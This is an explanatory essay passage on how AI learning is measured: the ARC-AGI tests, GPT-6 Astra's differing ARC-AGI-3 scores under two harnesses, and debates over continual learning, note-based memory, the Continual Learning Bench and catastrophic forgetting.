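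Pretraining is somewhat like evolution, since both happen before a learner meets a particular task and both help with many later ones. But Chollet argues that evolution can pass on only a little information, about things that affected survival and stayed the same for a very long time. People share most of their core knowledge with other primates. Genes could not contain the colour scheme of a puzzle set from 2019, whereas pretraining data evidently can. Fine-tuning on artificial ARC puzzles is even less like evolution, because engineers make those puzzles for this test. It is closer to coaching, and testers should count it as experience whatever they decide about general pretraining.

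Chollet advised comparing only systems with similar priors, and not using such a test on machines with more built-in knowledge than people. If pretraining counts as a prior, this advice would exclude o3 and probably the small model. CompressARC might qualify, but it solves only a fifth of the puzzles.

Even for the child, the line between priors and experience is uncertain. In 2019 Chollet described core knowledge as innate, but the competition reports of 2024 and 2025 describe it as acquired, typically before the age of four. If the later description is right, ARC treats some of what the child learned in her first few years as a prior and so doesn't count it as experience.

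## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

The ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come with examples. People using a new machine or program often have to find their own examples by pressing a button and seeing what happens. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, tests this kind of learning with small video games that have no instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the games with one harness and 99.9% with another.

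### Games without instructions

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. At every turn the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or select a square, depending on the game. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning.

A game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine rules from earlier ones. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness for these games, points out that a player has to keep what it has worked out from level to level while adapting to new objects and rules. A player that forgets what it has learned is therefore at a disadvantage even within a single game.

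The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and wanted every game to be new. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, they treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. When ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each game, not that any one person could solve them all. The phrase "any task a human can learn" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean any task a typical person can learn or any task that at least one person can learn.

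*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) uses recordings of people thinking aloud as they play. Both people and AI agents often tested hypotheses, but people explored without a definite hypothesis more often than the agents did. These exploratory moves can reveal a rule the player had not thought of, though they all count against the score in ARC-AGI-3.

### Counting actions

The score for one level is

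S = (h ÷ a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is roughly the median for the people who completed the level. The most a level can earn is 115%, and an unfinished level earns nothing. If people needed 20 actions and the model needed 40, it gets 25%. ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human median.

Later levels count for more. Each level's weight equals its number, so the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the model completed.

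| Play in a six-level game | Score |
|---|---|
| Every level, with as many actions as people | 100% |
| Every level, with twice as many actions | 25% |
| Five levels as efficiently as people, the last unfinished | 15 ÷ 21 = 71% |
| Three levels as efficiently as people, the rest unfinished | 6 ÷ 21 = 29% |

A score of 62.7% could therefore come from a model that finished every level but took about 26% more actions than people on each, or from one that played very well but got stuck in some games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, because many people leave levels unfinished, so 62.7% is not obviously below human performance.

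The formula counts only actions that affect the game. A model can reason for an hour before pressing a key without losing any points.

### Astra's results

ARC Prize tested Astra on its semi-private games, of which it has 55, with two harnesses.

- The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface. The model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep.
- The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's reasoning state from one request to the next and compacts long conversations, which means replacing older material with something shorter.

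The results also depend on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

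The best model in March scored 0.5%, so even the lowest score here was a large advance. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so differences of about a point among the adapter scores mean little.

Astra cost more to run at lower effort because it took more actions, and each action required another request to the model. The best Standard run cost about $475 per game, and the best adapter run cost about $340. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or roughly $20 per solved game.

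ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This figure must either come from play with the adapter or cover only the levels that Astra completed, because a run that efficient on 96% of all levels could hardly have scored as low as 62.7%.

### What Astra could remember

At the same effort setting, Astra's scores differed by 36 to 60 percentage points between the two harnesses because they handled the model's earlier observations and reasoning differently. Both runs used the same weights, so training cannot explain the gap, and neither harness gave Astra an explanation of the games.

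OpenAI had investigated the problem about five weeks earlier with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in the official harness of that time. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving a record of its moves with brief notes but not the plans behind them. It also dropped the oldest material once the context exceeded 175,000 characters. If each square of the grid takes one character, this limit holds at most 42 screens. ARC Prize mentions a level that takes people about 50 actions, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model finished it.

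When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes, so its figures don't show which mattered more.

Similarly, suppose the firm's trainee forgets her thoughts after each invoice and has only her notes. She can still apply a rule she wrote down, such as "tyres: stock", but if she had just begun to suspect that one supplier's bills follow a different pattern and hadn't written that down, she has to notice it again. Astra could sometimes recover a lost idea by reasoning harder about what was still in its context, which may be why extra effort helped so much with the Standard harness. When the evidence was no longer there, it would have had to repeat the experiment, using more actions.

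Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none", according to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW. This complicates the explanation above, because that setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve. The adapter's better handling of the game's history may therefore matter more than the reasoning itself, or Astra may have done its thinking in its visible replies. Only testing the two features separately could settle this.

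The comparison shows that how long learning lasts matters for a task-transfer definition, even over a few minutes. If Astra worked out a rule in the second level and had lost it by the fourth, a definition that requires only acquisition might count this as learning, even though Astra would be playing the fourth level without knowing the rule.

### From one game to the next

ARC Prize describes the adapter as passing state between requests, and each game involves many requests. Some press accounts described it more broadly, as giving Astra a memory across attempts. In its testing policy, ARC Prize says the Standard notes last "throughout the environment", which means for one game, and its account of the adapter does not indicate that anything passes between games. ARC Prize also requires companies to agree not to retain test data, so that they can't train later models on the semi-private games.

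Astra probably had no more experience of ARC-AGI-3 when it began its last game than when it began its first. The human testers played about nine games in a 90-minute session, so by the fifth they knew that the first level is a tutorial and that it helps to try each key. The human baseline therefore includes some practice with this kind of game, and Astra matched it without such practice, at least during the test.

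Lasting notes can make a large difference to scores. Agno, a software company, had agents play ARC-AGI-3 games and keep what they learned. It reports that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 without notes and 96.42 when it started with notes from GPT-5.6, while producing a third as much text per game. Nobody has verified these figures. The score with notes also measures something different, because a player who receives another player's notes no longer has to discover the rules.

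### The case for each harness

ARC Prize had a good reason to begin with a minimal harness, since people who know a test can build their own understanding of it into the software around the model, and the model then gets the credit. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves recorded from human players. It is a small version of Ned Block's lookup table and would be useless in a game nobody had recorded.

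Researchers at Duke University used three public games to develop a less extreme harness, which let a model write programs to search its record of past moves. The harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that such results do not carry over to unfamiliar games and that a future AGI would not need this kind of help.

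The Standard harness also makes it easier to compare models. Many press reports compared Astra's 99.9%, from the adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. TNW made the same comparison in its launch coverage but later said the fair one was 62.7% against 7.8%. Testers can also read a model's notes to see what lessons it recorded, whereas ARC Prize calls the state that the adapter preserves "opaque". Deciding what to write down is arguably part of learning too, so poor notes should count against the model.

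The first argument for the adapter is that ARC Prize's human testers could remember their thoughts from one key press to the next, so a harness that erases a model's reasoning after every action tests it under different conditions. OpenAI adds that its models are trained to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex use the same settings as the adapter. On this account, the Standard harness measures how well a model performs without the earlier reasoning it was trained to use.

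A common interface may not be neutral either. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the dispute in July was partly about whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features already available for Anthropic's models. In response, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost, but conceded that companies' different settings could make comparisons less fair.

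The adapter is legitimate by Chollet's test because it contains no knowledge of the games. It preserves Astra's own work, whereas the harness that pastes the firm's house rules into every conversation supplies what a person has already learned. The adapter seems the better test of whether a system can learn a game as a person does, but testers need both scores to find out how much of that ability depends on one company's way of managing memory. ARC Prize now labels the two results separately because, in its words, the harnesses "answer different evaluation questions".

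### Learning and memory in DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's framework for measuring progress toward AGI, by Burnell and colleagues, supports testing Astra with the adapter. The framework evaluates what a system can do rather than how, and it counts a model and its built-in tools as one system.

This makes intelligence depend on the harness, and Burnell and colleagues admit that tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures its ability to search. They recommend at least giving the human participants the same tools. For ARC-AGI-3, this would mean comparing Astra's Standard score with the scores of people who may take notes. It is hard to say what the human equivalent of the adapter would be, other than ordinary memory.

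The framework defines learning as the ability to acquire new knowledge, skills or behaviours "through experience, study, or instruction". It lists six kinds:

- forming concepts
- associating things that occur together
- learning from rewards and punishments
- learning by watching others
- learning a skill through practice
- learning language, including programming languages

ARC-AGI-3 tests some of these well. A player has to form concepts of unfamiliar objects and learn from the consequences of its actions. But nobody demonstrates or explains anything, so the games don't test whether a system could learn from a colleague. They also contain no language to learn.

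Burnell and colleagues list memory separately from learning, so if a system took in some information and later forgot it, they would count that as a failure of memory, not learning. Much of the gap between Astra's two scores would then reflect memory, and Astra might get a similar mark for learning with either harness. They acknowledge that the two are difficult to separate in practice. A player who has forgotten the second level's rule also learns less from the fourth level, because the new rule builds on the old one.

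In a footnote to their entry on learning, Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only during training or in context, and state that "truly robust and adaptive behavior" requires a system to learn and retain new knowledge and skills over time. Their framework assigns retention to memory and doesn't make it a condition of learning something, but they treat a system that cannot retain what it learns as incomplete. Astra's adapter preserves reasoning for the length of a game, which falls well short of the retention they describe.

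### Practice with similar games

The choice of harness does not affect how much Astra learned before the test. ARC Prize published the format and 25 games in March, almost six months before Astra's release, so OpenAI could have trained it on similar material. There is no direct evidence that it did, and ARC Prize designed the private games to differ from the public ones.

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, shows why the possibility matters. It scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares that score with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where it improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined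 rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on games of the same type, although his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

A model that knows a game's rules before its first move has recognised them rather than learned them from the game, as GPT-3 recognised the task of sorting reviews. Scoring by action count favours such a model most, because it needs no moves to discover the rules. ARC-AGI-3 can distinguish fast learning from prior knowledge only if its games are new to the model. Similarly, the regression exercise could separate the memoriser from the ridge learner only on tasks they had not been trained on.

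ARC Prize's account of how Astra played is some evidence that it learned during the games. Astra wrote down the mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of the game and planning moves. General habits for investigating games could also come from training, but such habits are closer to knowing how to learn than to knowing the answer. A test like Ning's, with familiar and unfamiliar combinations of rules, would show how widely they apply.

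Other harnesses have since brought older models to similar scores. TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia. Strands Agents, an open-source project, claims 99.95% for the same model with its own harness. It compares this with ARC Prize's 30.16%, but that figure comes from the semi-private games, and outsiders normally have access only to the public ones. ARC Prize's paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, while its current testing policy describes them as harder. If the claims for Opus 5 hold up, Astra's score with the adapter depended less on its weights than the headline suggested.

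### The claim of an AGI era

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke in September 2026 of an AGI era, and TNW describes the company as having declared that era based on Astra's 99.9% score. ARC Prize, however, said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, still praised Astra in a statement that OpenAI published with the launch. He called it the best model that ARC Prize had tested and singled out how efficiently it learned to solve unfamiliar games.

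These positions are compatible. With the adapter, Astra met ARC Prize's requirement of human efficiency in one kind of task, if efficiency means the number of actions. But ARC Prize's definition of AGI also covers "any skill", and ARC-AGI-3 provides almost no evidence about that, because its games exclude language, other people and knowledge of the world. The score is also a narrow measure of efficiency, because it leaves out the training before the test and the computing during it. Astra cost far more per game than a person.

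ARC Prize presented ARC-AGI-3 as a measure of the gap between AI and human-level general intelligence, but it described that gap as a moving target from the start and never said that passing the test would be enough. When a model closed the gap, ARC Prize declined to conclude that the model was AGI. Someone at OpenAI could fairly complain that the standard keeps moving. Failing such a test is good evidence that a system isn't AGI, but passing it removes only one objection to calling the system AGI.

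Other researchers questioned how companies arrive at their figures. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call it "benchmaxxing" when a company repeats a test under different conditions until the number improves. TNW notes that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3 and the published version gave 99.99%. The lower figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, so OpenAI may have switched to a better run. Such a switch would explain little of the disagreement, because the effort setting changed the adapter score by about three points, while the harness changed the best score by 37 points. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, was more forgiving, saying that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies should explain what changed when they revise a published score.

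A larger difficulty is that OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economic work, as EconoTimes, a business news site, pointed out in late October 2026. That is a task-breadth definition, and a test of learning unfamiliar games is evidence of AGI under a different one. EconoTimes adds that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a test built from professional work. At the launch, the independent firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra did better than its predecessor on long pieces of knowledge work but worse on a set of tasks weighted by economic value. Astra's 99.9% score shows that it can work out rules by experiment, but not whether it can already do a job such as bookkeeping.

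## A new job: learning that lasts after deployment

GPT-6 Astra had to remember what it worked out only until the end of one game, but most jobs last for years. Suppose the firm uses a language model as a permanent assistant to sort invoices, draft letters and answer suppliers, and its colleagues correct its mistakes. A person in that job would be much better at it after six months than on her first day. Several people who write about AGI think a model that can't improve in the same way hasn't learned the job, however well it performs.

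### The case that improvement has to last

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made this case in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools that used language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks and thought that impressive, but they didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things, thinking about what the audience liked and examining their own mistakes. He found no way to give a model that kind of feedback.

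Patel compares rewriting a prompt to a strange way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries once, makes a mistake and goes home. The teacher writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to a new student, who also gets one try. No notes would be good enough for a beginner to pick up the instrument and play well. Patel sees prompting the same way, because every conversation starts with a model that has no practice from earlier ones.

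Patel accepts that models learn from their context. When he wrote an essay with one, its first suggestions were bad, but they improved after he rewrote several paragraphs and showed it the results. The improvement disappeared when the session ended. He estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 a model would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. After six months, an AI video editor would then understand his preferences as well as a human editor would.

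In a reply to the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed Patel's claim that reinforcement learning is unlike human learning. He thinks people at work mostly notice whether something went well or badly and adjust, and that a model could do the same. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but he considers both to be differences of degree. He also guessed that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would handle Patel's podcasting tasks, and that nobody had yet made this easy to use.

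Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that "a human being is not an AGI". He said people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and rely on learning throughout their lives. He thinks the term AGI caught on as a reaction to narrow programs such as chess computers, and that pretraining then encouraged the idea of a finished general machine because more of it made models better at almost everything. Sutskever imagines something closer to a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little and goes off to become a programmer or a doctor. He agreed when the host, Dwarkesh Patel, described this as a mind that can learn to do every job, instead of one that already knows how.

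That is nearly a task-transfer definition, although Sutskever applies it to superintelligence. He also expects the system to learn the job after release, through a period of trial and error.

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", argues that having a skill includes being able to adapt. When we say that a professional can play the strategy game StarCraft II, we assume that after a few losses she'll cope with tactics nobody has seen before. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the game's top league but did not keep learning from its opponents. The post predicts that a short match would favour AlphaStar, while 100 games over a month would favour the human, who could study its habits. Some leading players suspected that the few opponents who met AlphaStar repeatedly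 in the league had already gained this advantage, but the evidence is only anecdotal.

The post also estimates that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar. It compares 60,000 years of self-play for AlphaStar with about 23 years of practice for the professional. The second figure assumes 16 hours of practice a day from birth to age 35, which strongly favors AlphaStar in the comparison. However, slow training can produce a fast learner. Astra's training was enormous, yet it needed fewer actions than the median person on most levels of ARC-AGI-3. The objection to frozen skills is stronger than the one about speed, because Astra apparently carried over nothing it had learned from one game to the next.

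Someone can learn a task and then forget it. A person with amnesia who picks up a card game in an afternoon and has forgotten it by morning did learn it, and Burnell and colleagues' framework would classify this as a failure of memory. But some jobs take months to learn. Much of what an editor knows after six months builds on what she knew after three, so she could not have learned it if she had forgotten each week's lessons by the next. If "any task a human can learn" includes such jobs, a task-transfer definition requires the learner to retain its lessons for months, or at least be able to recover them, even if the wording never mentions memory.

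### Memory as a tenth of the score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, such as mathematics, reasoning and speed, worth 10 points each. The list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of research on human ability tests. One of the ten is the missing ability, long-term memory storage, which means taking in new information from recent experience and keeping it.

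| Kind of storage | Points | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | 4 | Format a balance sheet by a standard discussed earlier in the week | 0 | 0 |
| Meaningful | 3 | Summarise the ending of a novel draft from the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Verbatim | 3 | Repeat an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100 overall, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 scored higher on seven of the ten abilities, but both models scored zero on storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90 with no storage and still be severely limited by "amnesia". They recommend reporting all ten scores.

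By 2025 people were already getting around the problem by putting whole codebases into a model's context. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", the use of a strength in one ability to cover a weakness in another. They class a long context as working memory, like a person's hold on a phone number she has just heard. They argue that using it in place of storage is inefficient and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails for work that builds up over days or weeks. They object to document search for a similar reason, since it retrieves facts but doesn't give a model a memory of its own experience. For real long-term memory, they suggest, for example, a module such as a LoRA adapter that keeps adjusting the weights.

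Most of these objections concern cost and capacity, so cheaper and longer contexts would weaken them. The example tests don't require a change of weights either, since a model with a good file of notes could presumably repeat an address it was given that morning. Aguilera Briones points out that the definition doesn't specify whether prompted performance is enough. If it is, a system's storage score will depend on its harness, as Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 did.

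### Broad training and long contexts

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued in a February 2026 interview with Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dario Amodei*) that models may not need to learn on the job as people do. He said that broad training already gives models far more knowledge than any one person has and generalises to tasks outside the training data, while the context can supply what is particular to a job. He describes in-context learning as similar to human learning on the job, though a little weaker and shorter-lived, and points out that a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. He thinks these two kinds of learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, but he isn't sure.

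Amodei's best example is programming. A new programmer might need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can read the code into its context and start work. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. When Patel asked about video editing, Amodei suggested that a model could look through the earlier interviews and the edit history, read what the audience had written, and ask Patel and his staff questions.

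The disagreement depends largely on how much of an experienced worker's skill a newcomer could recover from records. A newcomer could recover much of it from code, very little from saxophone recordings, and probably an amount in between from edit histories. An edit history shows what Patel cut but seldom why, although a model might infer his reasons from hundreds of cuts.

Capacity is also a problem. At 170 words a minute, a three-hour interview contains about 30,000 words. One interview a week for six months comes to about 800,000 words, or more than a million tokens, not counting the drafts, the comments and everything on the screen. Patel added that models reportedly get worse in very long contexts. Amodei answered that this can happen when a company trains a model on shorter contexts than it later offers to customers, and that longer contexts are a matter of engineering, not research.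 He may be right, but he gave no figures, and his company sells these models.

Two months earlier, Patel had posed a dilemma, quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, about the practice environments AI companies were paying for to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. Amodei replied that the practice is meant to make models generalise, just as pretraining doesn't aim to show a model every possible sentence. Patel also overlooks the effort a company would save by teaching a model Excel once before release, even if every copy could learn it at work.

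Amodei's argument is mainly about what AI needs to transform the economy. He expects trillions of dollars in revenue without continual learning, the ability to gain new skills and knowledge throughout use while keeping the old ones. Anthropic is working on continual learning anyway, and he saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two. He could be right about the economy even if today's models fail a task-transfer definition, because a model could be worth trillions and still be unable to learn some jobs that people learn. By the time of the interview, Patel rated models seven out of ten at picking clips, but he still couldn't help them get better.

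### How a model keeps notes

Written notes are the most common way to carry lessons from one conversation to the next. Andrew Lampinen, whose team compared prompting with fine-tuning on invented facts, writes in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that most chat platforms now have some form of textual memory.

1. During or after a piece of work, the model writes down what it may need later, such as "new tyres: stock, not transport".
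2. The harness saves the note in a file outside the model.
3. When a new conversation starts, the harness puts the file into the context. If the file is long, software searches it and adds only the parts that seem relevant.
4. The model reads the notes and works with the same weights as before.
5. If someone corrects the model, it can change the note.

Written notes can work well for rules that fit into a sentence. People can read and correct them, and a second copy of the model can use them immediately. Patel thinks pooling what copies learn, by whatever method, would give models a great advantage over people. If a hundred copies worked in a hundred offices, each could use what all the others had learned.

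Notes fail when the model leaves out something it will need. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code replaced long sessions with summaries. Patel found that it would often undo an improvement that had taken him and the model a lot of work to find, because the summary hadn't recorded why they made the change. The note about tyres has the same weakness. Perhaps the firm counts tyres as stock because it resells them. If it stops selling them, an assistant that has only the rule won't detect that the rule is out of date.

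Some lessons are also hard to put into words, as the saxophone example illustrates. Others make sense only to a reader who already has the concepts, as Steven Byrnes argued about linear algebra. The more notes a model has, the more it depends on search, and a search for "tyres" could miss a note about "wheels". More generally, Lampinen notes that a model can't fit unlimited notes or documents into its context, and that engineers can't train it on every conversation.

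### Measuring improvement over a run of tasks

Most tests can't show whether a system improves with experience, because testers reset it before each question. In the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026), a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, presents Continual Learning Bench, a benchmark for measuring this improvement. He argues that asking ordinary test questions in sequence would not be enough, because their designers made them independent, so solving one teaches a system little about the next. He wants tasks with three properties.

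- There must be something to learn that the model could not have picked up in training.
- The tasks must share a hidden structure, so that earlier ones help with later ones.
- The system must receive some feedback, such as a score, an error message or a comment.

The benchmark covers six areas: monitoring radio signals, software engineering, epidemiology, poker against opponents with exploitable habits, sales forecasting and database queries. In the database tasks, a system answers questions about data it has never seen. At first it needs many queries to find out which tables exist and how they fit together. By the tenth question, a system that learns should need far fewer. Then the designers drop some columns and rename others. The system has to work out which of its earlier lessons still apply, as the firm's assistant would if the invoice codes changed.

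Asawa and his colleagues run every system twice, once with its memory intact and once with its memory wiped after each task. They then compute

gain = reward with memory − reward without memory

Two made-up systems show why they report both reward and gain.

| System | Reward without memory | Reward with memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model that learns little | 70 | 72 | 2 |
| Weaker model that learns a lot | 30 | 55 | 25 |

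An employer who needs good work this week would choose the strong model, but a task-transfer definition should give more credit to the weaker model, even though it hasn't caught up by the end of this run of tasks.

In the first results, the simplest method earned the highest reward and usually gave the most reward or gain for its cost. It keeps all earlier experience in the context without summarising or sorting it. More elaborate and expensive memory systems did worse. Asawa concedes that the runs were of medium length and that longer ones might overwhelm this method.

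*Continual Learning Bench* (2026), the benchmark's paper, reports scores for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad. Its normalised gain of 18.2% was the sixth highest, but its normalised reward was only 3.5%. The notepad helped, but the model had done very badly without it and still did poorly. Gain can also mislead when it comes from avoiding failure rather than getting better. In some cases, the system without memory kept dropping to zero while the one with memory stayed at a modest level. The clearest improvement was in sales forecasting and radio signals. In sales forecasting, the reward with memory had risen by the third task and then stayed at that level.

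Two failures from the benchmark show what can go wrong after a system has received a lesson. In the sales task, a model learned that its forecast was too high and lowered it, then learned that the new forecast was too low. A person would try something in between, but the model went back to its first forecast. In the epidemiology task, a model with a notepad came across definitions that applied to its current work but dismissed them as belonging to a different study. A test of recall might not catch the second failure, because the information was available but the model didn't use it. This is one reason Asawa considers tests of factual recall insufficient. Some of Hendrycks and colleagues' storage tests are tests of factual recall.

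The first release mostly tested ways of managing the context, so it can't show whether notes or weight changes work better over a run of tasks. Asawa plans to add systems that update their weights. Results from SEAL, which fine-tunes a model on its own lists of inferences, are a discouraging sign for weight changes, because the model's answers about earlier passages got worse as it learned new ones.

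*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) surveys several other benchmarks of this type. SWE-Bench-CL arranges software problems from the same project into sequences. LifelongAgentBench uses tasks that depend on one another, and AgentCL controls the order of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning to test whether skills combine. FutureSim releases news in chronological order and tests forecasts of world events. News from after a model's training is a good test of learning because the model can't have seen it. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* adds a harder setting, in which every task is a small machine-learning research project, and measures how experience from earlier projects changes where an agent starts, what it tries and how well it does.

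### Catastrophic forgetting

Changing the weights would avoid some of the problems with notes, but it can destroy old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This can happen in a single training step, even in the small table of weights that earlier learned two of the firm's rules. There, an output near 1 meant stock and an output near −1 meant transport. Suppose the table has learned only that tyres, with the input (1, 0), are stock, so its weights are (1, 0). The engineer now teaches it that tyre fitting counts as transport. Fitting has a lot in common with tyres, so its input is (0.8, 0.6).

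1. For fitting, the table outputs 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8. The answer should be −1, so the error is 1.8.
2. The training step subtracts 1.8 × (0.8, 0.6) from the weights, which makes them (−0.44, −1.08).
3. The output for fitting is now −1, as it should be. But the output for tyres has fallen from 1 to −0.44, so the model puts tyres under transport.

The table can hold both rules. Weights of (1, −3) would give 1 for tyres and −1 for fitting, and training would approach them if the engineer kept alternating between the two examples. The model lost the old rule because the engineer had stopped training it on the old example. If the two inputs had shared no features, like (1, 0) and (0, 1), the second lesson would not have affected the first.

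A theory of human memory proposes a similar remedy. A brain region called the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly so that the rest of the cortex can learn them slowly, mixed with other experiences. AI researchers copied the idea by storing old training examples and replaying them. This seemed impractical as the number of tasks grew, so they tried many alternatives, such as protecting the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

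Lampinen thinks the field concentrated on the wrong problem. Researchers usually studied small networks, sometimes with only a few layers, and trained them on many tasks in turn. Larger networks forget less, and pretrained ones forget less than those that start from random weights. One reason is that in a wide network, the weight changes for different tasks overlap less and are closer to perpendicular, like (1, 0) and (0, 1). Language models go through several very different kinds of training one after another, and Lampinen argues that this could not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the previous one. Even when a network seems to have forgotten an old task, its early layers often preserve what it knew, and engineers can recover the skill by retraining only the output layers.

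He takes a similar view of loss of plasticity, in which earlier training makes a network worse at learning later tasks. Common training techniques reduce both problems without removing them. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. He proposes a different cure, a training method called continual backprop, and has founded a company to build agents that keep learning.

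Lampinen thinks a gap remains in cumulative learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and the new concept may improve her understanding of the old ones. Language models have trained on a vast number of tasks, yet they don't learn a new field as efficiently as that experience would suggest. They often learn well within a context, but nobody has a general method for carrying what they learned beyond it. Peter Voss also requires learning to be cumulative, but Lampinen's standard is higher if it requires that old skills make new ones easier to learn, as well as being retained.

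He adds that continual learning may not be necessary for any particular goal. Language models appear to have reached new insights without it, contrary to the claim in the November 2025 post on frozen skills that they never had.

### Whether any released model updates its own weights

As far as is publicly known, the leading general-purpose language models don't update their weights from use. Asawa described releasing a fixed copy as normal practice in 2026. A company may train its next model on conversations with the current one, but the company chooses what the model learns from, and what it learned reaches all customers at once, months later.

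This is partly for practical reasons. Lampinen mentions that updating weights often, or differently for each user, is expensive and technically difficult. If a company put the firm's rule about tyres into weights that all its customers share, the model might start to misfile another firm's tyres. A small separate update for each customer, like those that Doc-to-LoRA produces, would avoid this, but somebody would have to store, load and check thousands of them.

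The change could come gradually. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, replied to Patel's June essay that companies might fine-tune their models every week and eventually every day, using more and more data from real work. That would be clumsy, but an assistant that improved overnight might be hard to tell from a colleague who had slept on a problem. In a December 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel predicted that companies would release early versions of continual learning during 2026, and that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. Asawa suspects that today's methods are the wrong place to start, because researchers are trying to add continual learning to models that weren't designed for it. He would prefer a single phase of training that teaches a model to learn, after which the model keeps updating its weights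 in use.

### Speed of adaptation as a measure

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, propose replacing AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do and can also do useful things that people can't. They prefer to measure how quickly a machine adapts. They object to Hendrycks and colleagues' definition partly because they consider human thinking a needlessly narrow standard.

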